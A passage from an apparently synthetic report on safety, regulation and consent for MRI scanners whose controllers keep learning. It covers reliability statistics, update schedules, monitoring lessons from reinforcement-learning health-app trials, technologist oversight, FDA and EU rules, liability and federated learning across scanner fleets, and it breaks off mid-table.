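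0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) / (0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/100,000))

This reaches 95% after about 83,000 examinations, or 14 years on one scanner. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible for cars. For a new controller, 90% confidence could probably come only from tests of the interlock.

### Continuous updates or frozen versions

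The calculations above also assume that the policy does not change during the period. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software, and that carrying it over from earlier machine-learning versions is probably infeasible because nobody can fully explain how the models work. Taken literally, this rule makes it very hard to gather enough evidence if the policy is updated often. The table assumes 24 examinations on each of 250 working days and counts only those that a single version performed.

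| Update schedule | Examinations per version | Highest rate of harm consistent with seeing none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| After every patient | 1 | 95% |
| Daily | 24 | 12% |
| Weekly | 120 | 2.5% |
| Every three months | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Yearly | 6,000 | 0.05% |

Discarding all the old evidence is probably too strict, because a small update may leave most choices as they were. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the conservative method to software changes by describing how the failure rates before and after a change might be related. Later work, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews, applies confidence in the old version to the new one by assuming that the new one is an improvement. That assumption is doubtful for a scanner, because an update can improve the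 images by increasing the flip angle, which also increases heating.

Evidence about the interlock is easier to keep from one version to the next, because the interlock need not change when the policy does. Engineers can also test it much faster than patients arrive, since 300,000 simulated dangerous requests at one per second would take three and a half days. Passing this test would show that the interlock blocks the requests it should, but not that its limits prevent every injury. Engineers should repeat the test after each policy update, because a new policy may request combinations that no earlier one did.

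Frozen versions released every few months therefore look safer than continuous updates. Between releases, a copy of the policy could keep learning every night on a computer that cannot control the scanner, while the scanner uses the last approved version. Before a release, engineers would freeze the copy, test it on stored scans and phantoms, and run it in shadow mode. At 24 examinations a day, the 300 examinations in stage 1 would take two and a half weeks.

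The drawback of quarterly updates is a slower response. If a receiver coil starts to fail, a policy that updates daily might compensate within a week, whereas one that updates quarterly would keep producing poor images for months. But ordinary quality checks should find the fault, and a technician can repair the coil. Continuous updates would be worth the loss of evidence only for changes that are fast, common and hard to correct in another way, and nobody has shown that scanners undergo many such changes.

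A release can also begin with a few patients and expand as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes this for cars as "confidence bootstrapping", in which a record of safe operation supports a cautious prediction for the next, longer period. On a scanner, after 300 examinations without harm, the upper limit on the risk of harm is 1% per examination, so the expected number of injuries among the next 100 patients is at most about one. One serious burn would still be too many, so the first version would also need strong evidence from the interlock.

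### Online learning in trials of health apps

Reinforcement-learning algorithms have already updated themselves during registered clinical trials, though their actions were phone messages. In Oralytics, a trial with 79 dental-clinic patients in Los Angeles, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a message encouraging them to brush. Sensors in an electric toothbrush measured their brushing. The reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for sending too many messages, and the algorithm updated its policy every Sunday with data from all participants. After a pilot with ten people, the trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and each participant took part for 70 days.

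Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how they supervised it. They define algorithm fidelity as the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and to preserve data that scientists can use afterwards. Their monitoring system sorts problems into three levels:

- **Red:** harm to a participant's experience or to the scientific value of the data, such as far too many messages. The team has to act immediately.
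- **Yellow:** a failure that stops the algorithm from learning or adapting to the person, such as missing sensor data. The software switches to a fallback and emails the engineers.
- **Green:** a problem that staff must document so that later analyses can account for it.

The team chose the fallbacks in advance. Each morning the algorithm prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that lost contact could use the last one it had received. If the algorithm could not prepare a schedule, each message had a 50% chance of being sent. If data were missing or malformed, the software stored them but left them out of the update.

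All three fallbacks came into use, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The group also supervised MiWaves, a 30-day trial in which an algorithm with daily updates sent messages to 122 young adults who wanted to reduce, or were at risk from, their cannabis use. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, list the faults in both trials. The main ones were:

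| Trial | Fault | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Learning service went down twice, for two days each time | 23 and 24 people got no new schedule | Phones used the stored schedule |
| Oralytics | Algorithm could not read its database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 people got messages that ignored their data | Random schedule; engineers restarted the database |
| Oralytics | App data did not arrive, for six days and later for two | One person affected each time | Software left the data out of the update |
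| Oralytics | Central software did not wait long enough for schedules | Some people got blank schedules | Staff noticed; engineers fixed it the next business day |
| MiWaves | Computer ran out of memory | Algorithm and other software crashed | More memory and an automatic warning |
| MiWaves | Algorithm did not know that staff had removed fraudulent participants | Some people got decisions meant for others | Engineers fixed it within a day |
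| MiWaves | Algorithm lost track of the time of day | It made decisions from wrong data | Engineers fixed it within two business days |

Most of these faults had little to do with the learning method. They came from databases, connections and memory, which a scanner would also have. The mix-up of participants would be far more dangerous on a scanner, because a controller that used a heavier patient's record would underestimate the SAR. A random choice is an acceptable fallback for a toothbrushing message, but a scanner should return to its standard protocol.

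Neither trial detected anyone receiving an unreasonable number of messages, but with 201 participants in total, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Despite monitoring, an engineering fault made the records of seven Oralytics participants unusable. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), excluded ten participants because synchronisation problems had led to messages outside the intended 70 days. The equivalent on a scanner would be exploration that continues after a patient's add-on scan should have ended.

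*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible fault in HeartSteps, a trial that encouraged physical activity. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates. The real counts later overwrote these estimates, so nobody could reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions. A scanner's log should therefore keep the data exactly as the controller received them, even when staff later correct a patient's weight. Ghosh and colleagues also recommend fixing the update rule before the trial and recording every change to the code, as the MiWaves team did when it corrected the time-of-day fault.

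Even when everything works, an algorithm can appear to learn by chance. The Oralytics algorithm appeared to learn that messages helped people who had brushed poorly in the morning and had not opened the app the day before. Trella and colleagues then simulated the trial 500 times with no benefit from messages in that situation, and the same trend appeared. The evidence of learning was stronger in two other situations they highlight. Before releasing a scanner policy, engineers could run the same check by simulating the training with old and new settings that are equally good. If the simulated policies often seem to improve, the real improvement may be due to chance.

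### What an operator can see and stop

A technologist can check a sequence's predicted SAR, duration and operating mode before starting it, watch and talk to the patient during the scan, and look for faults in the finished images. But no one can check individual pulses as they happen. A controller that sends a pulse every 25 milliseconds sends 40 in the second a person might need to notice a problem and press a button. The interlock must therefore handle anything that can cause harm within seconds, while the technologist handles slower problems, such as a patient becoming distressed.

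The stop control must also be simple, and a physical button that cuts the radio pulses and gradients directly is a better choice than a voice command. In *Proof of concept for voice based MRI scanner control*, Chen, Gutt and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which language models carry out spoken commands. It completed 84 of 90 tasks in a real scanner room, but the command to stop a sequence worked only three times out of five because the scanner was noisy while running. Five attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, but the delay would be too long even if the command always worked. Commands took about 5 to 10.5 seconds, long enough for 200 to 420 pulses at 25-millisecond intervals.

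Guidance on remote scanning, in which a technologist operates the machine from another site, shows what professionals think a person must supervise. The American College of Radiology's *Remote Scanning* requires a fully qualified technologist to directly control the scanner at all times and give one examination undivided attention. A trained operator must also be on site, since someone nearby may notice a change in the patient's condition, a problem with an intravenous line or an object that should not be in the room. Any of these might be missing from the data a controller receives.

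The College's *Practice Parameter for the Supervision and Performance of CT and MR Imaging* adds that at least two MRI staff should be present in the restricted area around the scanner. The remote technologist should monitor the connection throughout, and staff need a plan for safely suspending the scan if control is lost. Technologists should use protocols that a radiologist has approved, and justify and record any departure from them. An exploring controller departs from the protocol by design, so a radiologist would have to approve the full range of settings beforehand, and the log would have to record each choice. These documents concern human operators, but a hospital has no good reason to require less supervision when software chooses the settings. At least during trials, a technologist should not oversee several learning scanners at once to save staff time.

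Constant supervision can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. If a controller proposed a bad setting once in 500 examinations, a technologist with 24 patients a day would see one about every 21 working days, after approving hundreds of good ones. Warnings help only if they are rare. A program that flagged the bad examination but also 5% of the good ones would give about 25 false alarms for every real one, and staff would soon dismiss its warnings. Penda's clinics had to adjust their program's thresholds for this reason.

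No hospital has a learning scanner, so nobody knows how strong automation bias would be in the technologists who supervise one. Researchers could measure it before stage 3 by mixing bad proposals into ordinary ones on a training console with no patient attached. If technologists caught 60 bad proposals in a row, the rule of three would put their miss rate below 5%. The bad proposals should be as rare as they would be in practice, because people who expect a fault every few minutes will look harder than they would during routine work.

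## Consent and regulatory approval

Suppose an adult has an MRI scan for a painful knee. After the scanner has acquired every image the radiologist needs, the patient stays in the machine for five more minutes while a controller tries other settings and learns from the results. Before the first such scan, the hospital has to decide whether the extra scanning is care or research. That decision determines who must approve it and what staff must tell the patient.

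### Care or research

The usual line between clinical practice and research comes from the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the 1970s. The report defines practice as care that aims solely to benefit the individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, and research as work that tests a hypothesis and contributes to generalizable knowledge. The five minutes of extra scanning are research under this definition, because the patient's images are already complete and the extra ones will not change the diagnosis.

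In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified*, Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that nearly all continuous learning in medical AI is research, even when the system is doing ordinary clinical work. They reason that a model's first training counts as research and that later training on patients' data is the same process. Patients would usually benefit just as much from a system that did not learn from them. The maker also has its own interest in the learning, because each additional patient improves the product. Staff might therefore feel pressure to use the system on someone who doesn't need it, especially a person with a rare condition whose data would be valuable.

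They make an exception for learning that serves only the patient it learns from, such as an implant that gets better at predicting one person's seizures. Within-patient optimisation fits this exception if it improves images that the patient needs and the hospital then discards the result. The exception no longer applies if the hospital adds the result to a policy for later patients.

The main case for lighter rules comes from the idea of a learning health system, in which hospitals gather knowledge as a normal part of giving care. Its defenders, including Ruth Faden and Nancy Kass, hold that oversight should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, regardless of whether it is called research or care. Applied to scanners, the argument would be that hospitals already change their protocols without asking each patient, and often learn little from the change. On this view, if radiologists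 consider two settings equally good, choosing between them at random shows which is better without disadvantaging the patient. Requiring a consent form for every scan would slow the work and limit the data to people willing to sign.

Sparrow and colleagues reply that the learning is still meant to help other patients. They also cite Howard Brody and Franklin Miller, who argue that patients need the distinction between research and care to protect them from exploitation. Others they cite would require something like a research protocol whenever a learning activity adds to patients' burdens.

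The learning-health-system argument is persuasive for a random choice between two accepted settings during a scan the patient needs anyway, but much weaker for the add-on scan. Even if the hospital ignores the label and weighs only risks and benefits, the patient bears a small risk and five minutes of discomfort for exploration that benefits only future patients. The present patient should therefore decide whether to have the add-on scan.

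An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, would first have to review the plan. Sparrow and colleagues say that such boards might sometimes waive consent, accept spoken consent, or treat agreement to the clinical use as covering the learning. Since January 2024, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations have allowed boards to waive consent for some minimal-risk studies, but only if the study would be impracticable without the waiver. That would be hard to argue here, because the patient is awake and staff can ask for consent.

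### What the patient agrees to

Staff should ask before the patient enters the scanner. Someone who is already lying inside it, with a technologist waiting, is in a poor position to refuse. The explanation should cover at least these points:

- The five minutes are for research, and the images are not expected to help with the patient's knee.
- Software will choose the settings, including some that the hospital doesn't normally use. A separate safety system will block settings beyond fixed limits, but cannot prevent every injury.
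- The patient may feel warmth or tingling and hear unfamiliar noises, and can stop at any time.
- Refusing or stopping will not affect the patient's care.
- The manufacturer may receive the data and profit from what the controller learns.
- The hospital can delete the patient's stored data later, but a policy already trained on them may retain their influence.
- A named person or department will deal with unexpected findings, or nobody will examine the extra images for disease.
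- The hospital will say in advance who pays for treatment if the scan causes an injury.

After the clinical images are complete, the technologist should ask the patient for consent again over the intercom, because someone who agreed in the waiting room may by then be in pain. Staff who invite patients to take part should not have a financial interest in how many accept.

Refusals also affect what the controller learns. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have severe pain, and 20 of those 30 decline while everyone else agrees. People in severe pain then make up 10 of the 80 patients in the training data, or 12.5% instead of 30%. The policy could come to favour long scans that only a comfortable person can tolerate. The hospital can't press people in pain to take part, but it could give more weight to data from those who do, or avoid using the policy on patients in severe pain until a separate test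 shows that it works for them.

Privacy rules may also require each patient's authorisation. US health-privacy law lets hospitals use de-identified records for research without it, but Sparrow and colleagues point out that continuous learning may not always work with de-identified data. For example, a controller that needs a later biopsy result must be able to link it to the right scan.

### Sedated patients and children

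A sedated patient cannot report heat or pain, and the interlock may not detect the problem. If exploration adds five minutes to the scan, the patient may also be sedated for five minutes longer. The patient could consent beforehand but could not withdraw during the scan. Hospitals should therefore exclude sedated patients, and anyone else who cannot ask to stop, from exploratory scans.

The FDA's rules for research on children depend on the level of risk. If the review board considers the extra scan minimal risk, one parent's permission can be enough, together with the child's agreement if the child is old enough. If the risk is higher and the child has no prospect of benefit, the risk must be no more than slightly above minimal, the study must be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's disorder or condition, and both parents must normally agree. A study that aims to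 improve scanner settings in general would probably not yield that kind of knowledge, so extending a child's sedation for it would be very hard to justify.

An awake twelve-year-old might reasonably take part in a five-minute scan with settings that experts have already checked. But if children contribute little data, the hospital should not assume that a policy trained on adults suits children. Stored scans and simulations can supply some of the missing data without keeping a child in the scanner.

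### Unexpected findings and other patients' time

The extra images may show something the clinical images did not, such as a possible tumour at the edge of the knee. They may also contain an artefact that looks like disease, because the controller used settings unfamiliar to radiologists. Sparrow and colleagues mention incidental findings as one way that extra tests for research can harm patients, since a false alarm can lead to further scans or a biopsy.

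The hospital has to decide how exploratory images will be reviewed before the study begins. Having a radiologist read every image takes time and will produce some false findings, but if nobody reads them, a real abnormality may go unnoticed. A reasonable compromise is to have a radiologist review any image that staff or software flag, compare it with the clinical images, and order a standard scan if doubt remains. The consent form should make clear that this review is not a full second reading.

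Patients outside the study can also lose out. If a scanner performs 24 examinations a day, adding five minutes to each takes two hours, enough for four 30-minute appointments. If the hospital kept its original timetable, the last appointment would start 115 minutes late. These patients have not agreed to wait longer for research. The hospital could instead run add-on scans when the next appointment is empty, or at the end of the day, and cancel them whenever an urgent case arrives.

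### Investigational-device rules in the United States

In the United States, the controller may also count as an unapproved medical device or an unapproved change to one. An investigational device exemption (IDE) allows the company or hospital responsible for a study (the sponsor) to test such a device on people. *U.S. federal safety standards, guidelines and regulations for MRI systems* (Delfino, 2015) explains that the IDE regulations apply to clinical research with MRI equipment and require investigators to consider how risky their study is.

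| Type of study | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| Cleared scanner, used in line with its cleared indications | Review board approval and rules on consent; exempt from the IDE regulations |
| Investigational device with non-significant risk | Review board approval, consent, monitoring and records; no IDE application to the FDA |
| Investigational device with significant risk | Review board approval, consent and an IDE approved by the FDA |

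A hospital that lets new software explore on a cleared scanner probably belongs in the second row, as long as the original interlock stays in control. The sponsor makes the first assessment of risk, the review board must agree, and the FDA can overrule both.

FDA's *Criteria for Significant Risk Investigations of Magnetic Resonance Diagnostic Devices* (2014) lists four MRI operating conditions that generally make a study significant risk: a very strong main magnetic field, high SAR, gradient switching that causes severe discomfort or painful nerve stimulation, and excessive noise. The field threshold is 8 tesla for most people but 4 tesla for babies up to a month old, so a 7-tesla study would exceed it for newborns but not for adults.

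These thresholds determine how much regulatory review a study needs, but not every setting within them is safe, so a study that stays within them can still need a strict interlock. The FDA's whole-body heating threshold, for example, is an average of 4 W/kg over 15 minutes. Five minutes at 12 W/kg followed by ten minutes of rest would average exactly 4 W/kg and so would not exceed it, although the scanner's own limits should prevent such a burst.

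The FDA also says that a study may be significant risk for reasons other than the operating conditions. In the knee case, the radiologist already has the diagnostic images, so a poor exploratory image should not hide disease. Once the hospital uses the learned policy to produce the diagnostic images, a poor image could lead to a missed tumour, and the review board should reconsider the classification even if the SAR has not changed.

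### Change plans for software that keeps learning

Permission for a study does not allow a company to sell a scanner that keeps changing. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes it as a route for moderate-risk devices, in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

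A predetermined change control plan lets the maker seek permission for such changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA explained how to write one for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. The plan has three parts:

| Part | What the maker must specify | Possible entry for a knee scanner |
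|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, its reason and expected performance; whether it is automatic; whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites; how often it happens | Retrain the choice of flip angle between 15° and 25° for adult knees, every three months, on all scanners |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the change | Test on complete scans from hospitals outside the training group; reject any version that misses more tears than an agreed limit; notify staff |
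| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, compared with the unmodified device | Better contrast, weighed against more heating and possible loss of other findings |

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan to "improve the images using whatever the scanner learns" would be too vague. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the maker of a controller cleared for knee images could not use the plan to add tumour diagnosis. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned.

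In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company has permission to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but tests the new version against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The company needs a new submission, even though the plan included the retraining. A scanner maker would also need one if its plan said it would test its policy against biopsy results and it then switched to radiologists' ratings.

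Automatic updates qualify in principle under the FDA's guidance, which explicitly covers "continuous learning", in which software changes the model without human review. The guidance suggests that makers set boundaries for these updates. In a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance*, FDA staff confirmed this but strongly encouraged companies to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that keeps learning after sale, and there is little sign of one. In 2024, Sparrow and colleagues wrote that regulators had mostly limited their approvals to systems that stop learning before clinical use. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that even ordinary change plans remain uncommon among AI devices.

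Testing makes continuous updates difficult in practice. The FDA defines test data as data that the algorithm never sees during training, and says they should generally come from different sites. A scanner that updated itself every night could not keep selecting versions by their scores on the same test set, because the algorithm would gradually adapt to that set. Quarterly releases would give the maker time to collect new test cases.

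The closest example in the guidance is a shoulder ultrasound device that adjusts its own acquisition settings as it looks for abnormalities. The authorised change is to retrain the model to detect abnormalities more accurately. The example doesn't describe the device trying untested settings on patients to see which work. A change plan covers how a new version reaches the market, but it doesn't automatically permit the experiments that produce that version, including live training on patients.

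At the FDA webinar, a member of a review board asked whether studies under an authorised plan would be exempt from the IDE rules. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA answered that it would depend on the device and the data. He thought most such studies would probably be non-significant risk, since a change that needed a full IDE might be too large for a change plan. His answer was informal, and the hospital's review board would still have to assess the five-minute scan.

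Sparrow and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two sets of rules. A small group of devices would learn under research oversight, and the maker would then release the results to other devices. For scanners, patients at a few hospitals could consent to exploration, while everyone else would be scanned with a frozen policy. The maker would collect data somewhat more slowly and with less variety, but most patients would not become research subjects just because they needed a scan.

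Mitchell (2024) reports in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* that Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, proposes supervising adaptive systems much as senior doctors supervise trainees. The comparison supports giving a controller more freedom after it has performed well. But a controller can't explain its decisions as a trainee can, and it may send dozens of pulses before its supervisor can react. Supervision of a scanner would therefore have to focus on testing each version of the controller and limiting the range of settings it can use.

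Site-specific learning can also make copies of the same system diverge over time and between hospitals, a problem Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) discuss in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. Two people with the same knee injury might then receive scans of different quality because of where or when they were examined. The FDA permits a plan to include local changes if the maker explains which conditions justify them. A different receiver coil would be a good reason for a local change, but a shortage of data at a hospital would not justify a less demanding pass mark there.

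The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiological closed-loop control covers devices that measure a variable such as blood pressure and automatically adjust a treatment to control it. The guidance probably does not apply to a scanner that changes its flip angle, because the scanner is controlling a measurement rather than a treatment, but its coverage of faulty sensors and safe fallbacks is still relevant.

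As of late 2026, the wider US rules are still developing. The FDA planned to finalise guidance on change plans for all kinds of device in fiscal 2026, according to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Its January 2025 guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetimes is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finish it in fiscal 2027. Agents that write pulse sequences face more uncertainty because they rely on generative AI. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorised any.

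### European and British rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation treats a systematic study of a device's safety or performance on people as a clinical investigation. When a study uses a CE-marked scanner (one that can be sold in the EU) within its intended purpose, the sponsor must notify the national authority at least 30 days ahead if the study adds invasive or burdensome procedures. It is debatable whether five more minutes in a scanner is burdensome. If the exploring controller falls outside the scanner's intended purpose, the fuller rules for clinical investigations apply, including an application to the authority and ethical review.

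A second difficulty is that the controller changes during the study. The sponsor must report any modification likely to have a substantial effect on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data, and normally wait 38 days before making it. If every nightly update counted as one, the study could not proceed. The original application would therefore have to describe the update rule and its limits, so that individual updates stayed within what the reviewers had approved.

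The maker of a scanner on sale must also consult its notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, about substantial changes. The EU's AI Act adds a provision similar to an American change plan. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires makers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. A classifier that ended scans early and then trained on its own missed diagnoses would create this kind of feedback loop.

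The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply to scanners. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that come under certain existing safety laws, including medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. From then, the maker of a scanner controller will need to meet requirements on risk management, training data, records, human oversight and accuracy. This could still change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties do not apply directly.

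Great Britain has its own device regulations and no equivalent of the AI Act. A company testing an unapproved device there must generally notify the MHRA 60 days before the study begins, and the study needs ethical approval. The company would therefore need much the same preparation for the five-minute scan as in the EU, but would not have the EU's specific duty on feedback loops.

### Who answers for harm

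If the knee patient suffers a burn during the exploratory minutes, responsibility depends first on the cause. The hospital could be responsible if staff entered the wrong weight or ignored a complaint of heat, and the maker could be if the interlock failed or the controller exceeded its approved range. In the United States, researchers must tell participants in studies above minimal risk whether compensation is available for injuries, but the FDA's rules do not require them to provide it.

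Responsibility is less obvious when the injury comes later. Suppose staff repeatedly record the wrong weight for patients in the study, the maker trains on those records, and the new policy injures someone the following month. The hospital supplied the bad data, but the maker chose to train on them and release the result. The maker also departed from its change plan if it skipped data-quality checks that the plan required.

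The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and require courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker can be liable for a defect that appears after sale if the defect comes from an update within the maker's control. A mistake by someone else does not reduce what the maker owes the injured patient, though the maker may be able to recover money from the hospital afterwards. This is sensible for learning scanners, since a patient could not be expected to find out which hospital's records had changed the control policy.

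Liability is less certain in the US, because it depends largely on state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed injury claims against the maker of a device that had reached the market through the 510(k) process, so clearance alone would not protect a scanner maker from such claims. No American court is known to have ruled on a scanner policy changed by hospital data, and a court might divide responsibility between the maker and the hospital.

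Contracts between the hospital and the scanner's maker should settle who checks the data, who can release an update and who insures the study. A hospital that retrains a scanner without the maker's agreement may take on a manufacturer's duties. Both sides also need a log that links each scan to a policy version, and each version to the data and tests behind it. Without this log, an injured patient might be unable to show whether the hospital's data, the maker's update or an error during the scan caused the injury.

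## How scanners would pool experience and how errors would spread

A single scanner would gather experience very slowly. Walker-Samuel used 6 million BlochGame rounds for training. At 24 seconds each, the length of one of his two printed games, they would take 144 million seconds. A scanner that practised for 5 spare minutes in each of 20 examinations a day would collect 6,000 seconds daily, so it would need 24,000 days, or about 66 years. A fleet of 1,000 such scanners would need 24 days.

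These figures are only a rough guide, because the 24 seconds comes from a single example. At 38.7 seconds per game, the figure from the other printed game, one scanner would need 106 years and the fleet 39 days. A controller for real patients might need more games because its task would be harder, or far fewer because it could start from a policy trained in simulation.

A thousand scanners would not learn a thousand times as fast as one. Much of the experience would be repetitive, because the 12 or 13 games played in five minutes would all involve the same patient. If the fleet updated its policy every night, training would finish after only 24 updates, and each version would play 250,000 games before an update could use the results. The benefit of pooling is clearer for rare cases. If one examination in 10,000 shows a certain abnormality, it would appear about once every 500 days on a single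 scanner and twice a day across the fleet.

### Three ways to share experience

With central collection, every scanner sends its measurements, settings and rewards to one server, which trains a single policy and sends it back. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) describes a system like this for robots. A robot that is unsure what to do can call a remote human operator, whose actions become training data for the whole fleet. In one experiment, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed blocks in two laboratories about a kilometre apart. The method assumes all the robots have the same possible states and actions, which is true of identical arms but not of scanners from different makers. The main advantage of central collection for scanners is that engineers can inspect the raw records, delete any from a faulty machine and retrain, but it requires patients' data to leave the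 hospital.

Federated learning keeps the data in the hospital and shares only the policy's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A server sends the current parameters, θ, to all N sites.
2. Each site trains the policy on its own data and obtains new parameters, θᵢ.
3. The sites send these parameters to the server.
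4. The server averages them and starts the next round with the result.

The average is

new θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Nθ_N

The weights w add up to 1. In federated averaging, the standard method, they are equal or proportional to the amount of data at each site. Suppose three hospitals with 500, 300 and 200 scans arrive at values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for one parameter. Weighting by data gives a new value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.4.

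Hospitals can encrypt the parameters they share, because these may reveal something about the training data. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Ver Steeg, 2026) describes a system in which sites encrypt their parameters and the server combines them in encrypted form. Groups with one large site and several small ones did better than groups of equal-sized sites, especially when data were scarce. The task was to classify brain scans, so the result may not carry over to scanner control. Federated learning also does not protect the patient in the scanner, since each site still has to explore.

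AI agents could share written notes instead of parameters. The agents in *A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA* keep linked text files of methods, corrected assumptions and repeatable tests, with links to the evidence. So far, one research group has used these notes. If hospitals shared them, a note that a certain coil needs a longer delay could change the sequences agents write in another country. People can read a note and delete it, which is much harder with a single lesson stored in a neural network. But an agent may apply a note to the wrong scanner, so each note should include the scanner model, software version and supporting test.

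### How scanners and hospitals differ

All three designs assume that what works at one site will work at another. Chen, Roos and colleagues (2026), in *An Open‐Source, Reproducible MRI Data Acquisition and Reconstruction Workflow Using Pulseq*, tested that assumption on nine scanners from four makers. They ran two standard brain sequences in the Pulseq format and compared the images with those from each maker's own sequences. The scanners differed in many ways that would affect a shared policy:

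| Difference | Values in the study | Possible effect on a shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main magnetic field | 3 and 7 tesla | More heating and more distortion at 7 tesla |
| Receiver coil | 12 to 48 channels | Different noise for the same settings |
| Strongest gradient | 40 to 200 millitesla per metre | Some settings impossible on older machines |
| Sign of the frequency shift that selects a slice | Reversed on one maker's scanner | A slice 30 mm above the centre becomes one 30 mm below it |
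| Echo time in the makers' own versions of one sequence | 2.18 to 4.21 milliseconds | Different contrast under the same protocol name |

Experts at each site had tried to match the makers' sequences to a detailed description, but the sequence on the GE scanner lacked fat suppression. Fat in the scalp appeared so bright that the software scaled the brain darker. The image differed from the Pulseq version by 21% in a phantom but by 73% in a person, so a phantom test alone would have missed most of the problem. A controller that used brightness to choose its next setting could have responded to the darker brain as if the signal were weak.

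On the Siemens scanners, changing the reconstruction software affected the images more than changing the sequence. Hospitals that pool data should therefore share k-space data as well as finished images where they can. Pulseq ran the same sequences on all nine machines with small, documented changes, which removes one source of variation, but the machines still differ in field strength and coils.

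The same person can look different on different machines. Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, scanned 20 volunteers on six 3-tesla scanners each. They cite earlier findings that, for some measurements, the differences between scanners are as large as those between people. Copying one scanner's settings to another can also reduce image quality. For functional brain scans, the group therefore set each scanner's flip angle α from its repetition time:

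cos α = e^(−TR/T1)

The flip angle that gives the strongest signal depends on the repetition time. If grey matter has a T1 of 1.5 seconds, the best angle is 59° at a repetition time of 1 second and 75° at 2 seconds. A policy that had learned to use 59° on a scanner with the 1-second repetition time would lose about 4% of the signal on a scanner with the 2-second one. It could avoid this loss if its inputs included the repetition time.

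Scanners also change over time. Both Philips machines in the study received new software partway through, and one ran three versions. Scanners from a single maker can also differ from each other. *Characterization of Portable Ultra‐Low Field MRI Scanners for Multi‐Center Structural Neuroimaging* covers 17 sites with the same make of scanner, but the models and software versions varied.

Dividing a fleet by scanner type may work better than by hospital. In *The MR neuroimaging protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program*, the scanner platform or unexplained variation had the largest effect on some measures, such as image smoothness. The individual site generally had a small effect.

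Patients also differ between hospitals, so a policy trained on pooled data can learn the wrong setting even when the machines are identical. Suppose a sports clinic uses a flip angle of 20° and its images average 0.8 for quality, while a hospital for older patients uses 25° and averages 0.6. The 20° angle looks better in the pooled data, but the scores may differ because athletes lie still more easily. To separate the effect of the angle from that of the patients, each site would have to try both angles on similar patients.

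### When averaging hurts a hospital

Suppose nine hospitals would get better images by raising the flip angle by 2°, and a tenth, which has an old coil, by lowering it by 8°. The average change, an increase of 1°, helps the nine but makes images at the tenth worse. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that no single policy can be best for every site when the same actions have different effects at different sites.

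Tun and colleagues studied the problem with eight simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Four trained in an empty arena, two among 20 randomly placed pillars and two in a dense grid of 25. The robots in the empty arena soon had little left to learn, but they still made up half of an equally weighted average. The table shows how often the trained policies reached the goal. The first row gives the results for a robot trained alone in the layout shown.

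| Method | Empty | Random pillars | Dense grid |
|---|---|---|---|
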